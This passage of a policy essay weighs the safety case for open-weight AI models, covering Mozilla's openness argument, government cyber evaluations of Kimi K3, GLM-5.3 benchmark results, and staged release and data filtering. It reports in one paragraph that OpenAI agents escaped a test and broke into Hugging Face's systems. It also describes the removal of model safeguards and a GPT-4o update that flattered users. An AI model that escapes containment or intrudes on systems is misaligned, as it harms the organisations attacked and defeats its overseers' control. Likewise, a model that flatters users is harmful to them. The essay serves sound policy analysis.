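Apertus is much less capable than the best open-weight models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). Even so, the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. But buyers can't currently get a model near the frontier whose training data is disclosed. GLM-5.3 is also far larger than Apertus, so secrecy may not be what makes it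 better.

### What outsiders can find and fix

Mozilla has been making its safety argument since October 2023, when Surman, Bdeir and François drafted an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it. François, Péran and colleagues developed the argument in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), after a second meeting of Mozilla, Columbia and more than 45 experts. They write that outsiders can scrutinise open systems, that many developers can work on safety problems independently, and that people from different cultures can have a say in what counts as harm.

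There is good evidence that openness helps with scrutiny. Some research on how models work requires access to the weights, which a closed provider's API does not give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. The paper is mostly about the risks of open weights, and its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, so they had little reason to exaggerate this benefit.

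Researchers can scrutinize a model more thoroughly when its training data is open too. A researcher who finds that GLM-5.3 gives dangerous medical advice can't search its training data for the cause, but could search the data for Apertus if it had the same problem. Mozilla's argument is therefore stronger for fully released systems than for open-weight models.

The evidence on repair is more mixed. Anyone with the weights can change a model, so a hospital doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix a problem. But a closed provider can correct a fault for every customer at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders without access to the weights found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people already had copies and were downloading it more than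 three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but users wouldn't have to install it.

Hugging Face provided the best recent example of openness helping defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the site's systems. Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and stop it, Columbia IGP reports. This is only one case, but it shows that a defender who depends on a closed provider can be left without help in an emergency. The attack also came from a closed laboratory, so keeping weights secret does not guarantee safety.

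The claim that openness spreads power is harder to test. Open weights let people run capable AI without a large laboratory's permission, which became valuable when Anthropic had to disable its best models in June. But about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads, so power may not spread very far. The download figures also don't show whether spreading power prevents accidents or attacks.

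François and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their own approach. They found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for images and sound, and weak protection against prompt injection in AI agents. Developers who use open models also have to add their own safety filters, so the inconvenience Krikorian complains about is a safety problem too.

### When the user is the threat

Mozilla's framework treats safety as a property of the whole system, which is right for a responsible organisation. A hospital can filter a model's answers, limit who may use it and keep records with governance software such as Trail's. But this assumes that whoever controls the system wants it to be safe. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove a separate filter.

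Safeguards inside the model are not much better. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that users can remove these safeguards much more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. Mozilla's side had recognized the problem by 2024, when Basdevant and colleagues wrote in their list of debated topics that current methods of training a model to behave were "worthless" as protection once the weights were public, because a malicious user could cheaply undo them.

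People have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to a count by Casper and colleagues. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is probably the clearest documented harm from open weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or see who is using it. People sometimes get around closed models' safeguards too, but the providers can close an account, correct the weakness or switch the model off.

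Governments have tested the danger most directly in computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares the model with the best closed American ones.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
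| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the model would probably do worse against a company that had them.

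*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* uses these results to suggest that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But the results were out of date within about a month. The same article reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for the closed leader, Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its figures for Kimi K3 and the older GLM-5.2 almost exactly match those of the two government institutes, so its score for GLM-5.3 is probably reliable too.

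Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, which is useful to defenders, but the model also got better at exploiting them than the company intended. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai's results make this plausible, although OpenAI competes with these models and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before Brockman's warning.

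Tests of a model's abilities don't show how often criminals use open models, which will be hard to measure because nobody can monitor all the downloaded copies. The evidence is thinner for other dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and at Z.ai.

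### How much risk a release adds

Supporters of open models reply that the risk should be measured against the tools attackers already have. Siegel writes that what matters is whether open models "add meaningful risk beyond what is already available", and notes that closed models leak and people bypass their safeguards. Basdevant and colleagues describe the same approach, citing a 2024 review that found much of the research on the dangers of open models lacking in evidence. This is a fair standard, because a model adds little risk if it only helps a criminal do what a search engine already makes possible.

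However, Kimi K3 should be compared with what an attacker can actually use. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. A weaker model that carries out harmful requests may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses them, so Kimi K3 could add risk even though it came well behind in the tests.

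Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each new open model raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, every release would look acceptable, but ten releases would raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers regularly review the total increase. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools, so both sides are often guessing.

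A large model's size offers some protection against misuse, because few people outside well-funded groups can run it. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

### Time to prepare

Because open models trail closed ones, defenders get some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. In July UK AISI estimated open models' lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten. A software company with early access to a closed model can use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff will probably not be ready in seven months.

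Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. Uren interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean the same thing. If Uren is right, a government that restricts one model will achieve little unless other countries do the same, and better defences matter more. But that doesn't mean developers should release every future model, because later ones could be much more dangerous.

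Staged release can give defenders a little more time. Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions and held back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The precedent is welcome, but two weeks adds only about a tenth to the time defenders already have. The main value of a staged release is that the developer can still withhold the weights if the tests go badly.

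Tse and colleagues turn this into a rule with three zones. Developers can fully release a model in the green zone, should restrict or stage its release in the yellow zone, and should suspend release in the red zone. They judge a model by what a capable attacker could do with it after removing the safeguards, and they set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai helped write the rule and uses its own release as an example of good practice, so outsiders should be cautious about assuming it would apply the red zone strictly to its own models.

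Mozilla's framework has no equivalent of the red zone. It records that its authors disagree about whether developers should open the most advanced models, and Surman presents the lack of a prescribed level of openness as a strength. That is reasonable for a shared vocabulary. But governments also have to decide what to do about a model too dangerous to release, and for that they will need something closer to Z.ai and Concordia's rule.

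The most promising safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data before the weights are published, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to restore. Casper and colleagues report that in one study this took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though an attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering is less promising for cyber skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information.

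Outsiders can check such filtering properly only if they know what was in the training data. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much they removed. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release would also want the data recipe, which Mozilla could not find in any of the sixteen releases it examined.
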